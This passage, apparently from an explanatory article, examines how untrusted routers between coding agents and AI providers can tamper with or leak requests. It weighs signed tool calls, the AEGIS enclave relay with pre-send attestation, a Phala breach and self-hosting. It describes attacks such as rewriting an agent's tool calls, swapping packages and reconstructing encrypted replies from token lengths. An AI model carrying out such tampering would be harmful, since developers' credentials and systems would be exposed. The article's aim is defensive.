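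sign-c has a separate, optional layer that could help. The checking program encrypts the body of the request so that only the gateway can decrypt it, and leaves the model's name readable so that the router knows where to send it. A router that saved the request would then have only ciphertext. The router would also lose any feature that depends on reading the body, such as filtering secrets. The encryption ends at the gateway, so the password is still readable there and at the model. All of this requires the provider's cooperation.

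### Whether providers have shipped signatures

When Liu and colleagues published their study in April 2026, they knew of no major provider that signed tool-call arguments for clients to check. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of technical controls on AI, seems to contradict them by reporting that two of four vendors offer tool-call signing, through existing mechanisms at Anthropic and on Google's Vertex platform. OpenAI enforces the format of tool calls without signing them, and Amazon's Bedrock keeps audit logs.

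The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a signed response. The signatures in the survey let only the provider verify that a tool call is its own, so a client can't rely on them alone to check a command before running it. The provider wouldn't reliably catch tampering later either, because the next request goes through the same router, which could restore the original tool call before forwarding it. As of late 2026, no major provider appears to have shipped the kind of signature Liu and colleagues asked for.

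Some smaller companies do advertise signed responses. Phala, which hosts models in enclaves, lists a Qwen model "with end-to-end ECDSA response signing" (ECDSA is a widely used signature method). *AEX* (2026), which proposes a protocol for signed responses, also allows a trusted gateway to sign on the provider's behalf. The client can then detect tampering that happens after the gateway signs, but has to trust the gateway to pass on what the provider sent.

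The remaining work for a common standard seems manageable. *AEX* says the standard still needs rules for finding a provider's keys, shared test cases, and agreement on where each event in a streamed response begins and ends. It describes these as engineering tasks rather than unsolved problems in cryptography.

### How AEGIS seals a router

AEGIS doesn't need the provider to change anything. It divides the router into two parts. The operator's ordinary server, called the host, still manages customers, billing and provider accounts. A small program in an enclave receives the request, forwards it to the provider unchanged, and returns the reply unchanged. The host selects an approved provider and supplies the account key, but it can't supply an address, because the permitted addresses are part of the enclave's code.

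This protects the developer only if the enclave really runs that code. Attestation lets the client check this in five steps:

1. The hardware measures the code by computing a hash of the exact program loaded into the enclave. Any change to the program changes the measurement.
2. A helper program on the developer's machine sends a fresh nonce. The hardware signs a statement containing the nonce and the measurement, with a signature that traces back to the company that makes the platform.
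3. The statement also contains a hash of the certificate for the current encrypted connection. Without this, a dishonest host could pass along a genuine statement from an enclave while the developer's connection ended somewhere else.
4. The helper compares the measurement with one that the developer obtained earlier by auditing the published source code and building the program from it. It also refuses any enclave running in debug mode.
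5. If every check passes, the helper sends the request and the router's access key over that connection. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The fourth step needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who builds the same source gets the same program. The operator must also enter each release in a public log that nobody can rewrite undetected. This makes it hard for the operator to show one customer a clean version and give another a doctored one.

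### Why the check has to come first

Some earlier enclave gateways send their proof back with the response. By then the router already has the database password, so if the proof is bad, the developer can only replace the password.

A signature at the end of a streamed reply can still catch a rewritten tool call if the agent waits to check it. But agents often process a reply as it arrives, and may act on a tool call before the signature reaches them. AEGIS sends each piece over the verified connection, so the host can't alter a piece without breaking the encryption's integrity check. It also marks a reply as complete only when the provider's own end marker arrives, so the client can tell if the host has cut it short.

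Xie and colleagues define the protection as a guessing game. A dishonest host picks two requests, and a hidden coin toss decides which one the client sends. The host watches everything it can and guesses. Its advantage is

|P(correct guess) − ½|

They prove that this is negligible if the hardware and encryption are sound, the relay code leaks nothing, and the two requests produce the same visible sizes, timings and token counts. The host therefore can't tell a request containing `blue-teapot-17` from an otherwise identical one containing `blue-teapot-18`, but it can easily tell a short request from a long one. The assumption about the relay code rests on tests and manual review, since nobody has yet fully verified the code by machine.

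### How AEGIS performed

The researchers ran AEGIS on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tried all four attack classes: tool-call rewriting, package swaps, triggered rewriting and passive copying. All four succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. Attempts to make the host redirect requests or name an unapproved provider also failed. When the researchers recorded the host's network traffic during a live reply, they found only ciphertext.

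These tests support the design more than they measure a success rate. An operator who can't read a request can't search it for keys, no matter how good the search program is. The protection would fail if the enclave's code contained a hidden leak, so customers need to be able to audit that code.

The trusted relay has 851 lines of code. By a broader counting method, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source enclave gateway has 10,434. The researchers planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the faults Codex missed let the host control the model name inside a request. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean code.

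Ten faults are too few for a precise estimate. Finding all ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 69%, and finding eight is consistent with a rate as low as 44%. The faults were also isolated examples, and a dishonest operator would try harder to disguise a fault. The researchers call the test a calibration exercise and don't claim that it proves an audit complete. A developer who uses a coding agent for the audit should connect it directly to a model provider, because an unverified router could edit the agent's findings.

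The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same code outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for about 2 milliseconds. Larger requests take longer to encrypt and copy, so the delay rose to 52 milliseconds for 1 megabyte and 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds. A long coding session can produce large requests, but even these delays are short compared with the second or so that a model call took in the tests.

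### What a sealed router still exposes

The host still learns several things:

- the lengths of requests and replies, their timing, and the number of tokens
- which provider and account handled each request
- the access key that the developer uses to sign in to the router, which AEGIS gives the host so that it can identify the customer

Message sizes can reveal some of the content of encrypted replies. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier attack that reconstructed text from one by working out the length of each token in sequence. A router operator is better placed to do this than an eavesdropper, because it handles every connection and can collect training data through its own provider accounts. Lengths alone wouldn't identify a random key, since too many keys have the same length, but they could reveal the general meaning of an explanation. Padding messages to standard sizes would help, but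 the prototype doesn't do it.

AEGIS also relies on the enclave hardware. Its security claims exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as a processor's memory access patterns. Researchers have used side-channel attacks to break other enclave designs.

The enclave has no control over a request once it reaches its destination. One of the three services AEGIS supports, OpenRouter, is itself a router, so OpenRouter and any later hops can read the requests sent to it. In the Dragos experiment, the intruders broke into hosting companies, and a sealed router in front of those companies would still have sent them readable requests.

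In AEGIS, the operator owns the provider accounts, just as Liu and colleagues owned the account behind their leaked key. If a provider lets account owners view saved requests, the operator could also read there the text that the enclave had hidden. A developer can ask the provider not to store a request, and the host can't remove that instruction from the body. But the developer still has to rely on the provider's promise, which has the weaknesses described in the last section.

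### Other uses of enclaves

The open-source gateway in the code comparison comes from OpenGradient. It runs a more complete router inside the enclave, including the code that selects providers and handles payment. It supports more providers than AEGIS and issues signed receipts that a customer can check later or show to someone else. However, it transforms requests, so a valid attestation proves that the approved code ran but not that the provider received the customer's exact words. The customer also checks the gateway's proof only after sending the request.

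Other services run the model in an enclave. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Tinfoil and Privatemode let the client verify the whole system before sending a prompt. This protects the provider's end, which AEGIS leaves exposed, but customers can use only the models that the service hosts.

The two approaches could work together. Xie and colleagues suggest that a sealed router could require attestation from the next machine before forwarding anything. If every later machine did the same, the router would only need to carry ciphertext. Their prototype covers a single hop and doesn't yet include this check.

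### Phala's breach and its enclave label

Phala's breach in autumn 2026 is a warning about labels. That August, Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), a catalogue page for a hosted model, carried the label "GPU TEE". A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave. The page listed a signed receipt, an attestation report for the gateway and an attested connection to the model. It also included an instruction for customers to check the evidence with a verified client.

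Requests sent to this model through OpenRouter were the ones exposed in October on the server that lacked its full security protections. ENTER.CO reports that the intruder also obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines.

It is unclear from the public accounts whether the affected requests were supposed to follow an attested path. A proper check should have rejected a server without the required protections, so perhaps nobody checked these requests, the check was faulty, or it covered only the gateway and not the server behind it. In any case, the label on the model's page didn't keep the requests from reaching an unprotected machine.

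A developer using OpenRouter would also have had trouble checking the server themselves. Their encrypted connection ended at OpenRouter, so they couldn't bind Phala's attestation to it. OpenRouter could have checked the server before forwarding each request, but the developer would then have had to trust OpenRouter's check. Phala's page also directed customers to the receipt to find out which provider had served them, but a receipt exists only after someone has processed the request, which is too late to protect a password in it.

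In an unrelated incident in June, a flaw in Phala's cloud interface let an attacker change virtual machines and add a malicious script, according to the company's *Security incident notice* (2026). The script may have read environment variables after the machines decrypted them. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) adds that the attacker didn't own those machines, and that the company has fixed the flaw and undone the changes. An enclave keeps outsiders from reading its memory, but it can't keep secrets from a program running inside it. A customer who compares measurements would notice an added script only if the measurement covers it.

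### Direct access and self-hosting

A developer can avoid many of these problems by not using somebody else's router. The table compares the options for a request that contains the database password.

| Arrangement | Who can read the password | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | The router, any later hops and the provider | None beyond the router's fees |
| Router with signed responses | The same parties, though the client can reject altered tool calls | The provider has to issue signatures |
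| AEGIS | The provider and any hops after the enclave | The operator has to install it, and someone has to audit each new relay version |
| Model in an enclave, checked before sending | Only the verified code, if it and the hardware are sound | A limited choice of models |
| Direct access | The provider | Separate accounts, and no automatic fallback |
| Self-hosted router with direct provider accounts | Whoever runs the router, and the provider | Maintenance and quick security updates |
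| Self-hosted model | The organisation that runs it | Hardware and staff |

Direct access to a provider needs no new cryptography or audit, and it prevents a router from rewriting tool calls or copying secrets. According to UA.News, Moore recommends that organisations run models on their own equipment where possible and otherwise work directly with a major provider. Developers who go direct lose the router's single bill and automatic fallback, and direct access may not be possible in regions where providers restrict it. The provider still receives the password, so a secret filter remains useful.

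A company that wants those features can run its own router, which removes the outside operator but leaves the company responsible for securing it. Crosley counts eleven LiteLLM advisories that entered a public database of Python vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026, most of which had been public since June. Every final LiteLLM release published before 9 August was vulnerable to a flaw that exposed provider keys through redirected requests (CVE-2026-84377). Upgrading fixed the flaw, but one suggested workaround was to turn off a setting that was already off by default, so many companies that followed it would have changed nothing.

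An organisation that also runs the model itself keeps its requests in-house, at a cost that depends on the model's size. The DeepSeek model in Phala's breach has 284 billion parameters, so its weights alone need 284 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, and the server needs more to process conversations. Phala charged $0.44 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens for it. A session with 10 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost about $4.53, which a small team would struggle to match with its own hardware. Self-hosting also excludes models whose developers don't release the weights. The organisation also has to detect break-ins on its own servers.

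A company can use different options for different projects. Network Security Magazine recommends self-hosting or direct access to a leading provider for the most sensitive data. A team could follow this advice for projects that contain production credentials and use a router for public code. It would then have to keep the agent working on public code from opening files in the sensitive projects.
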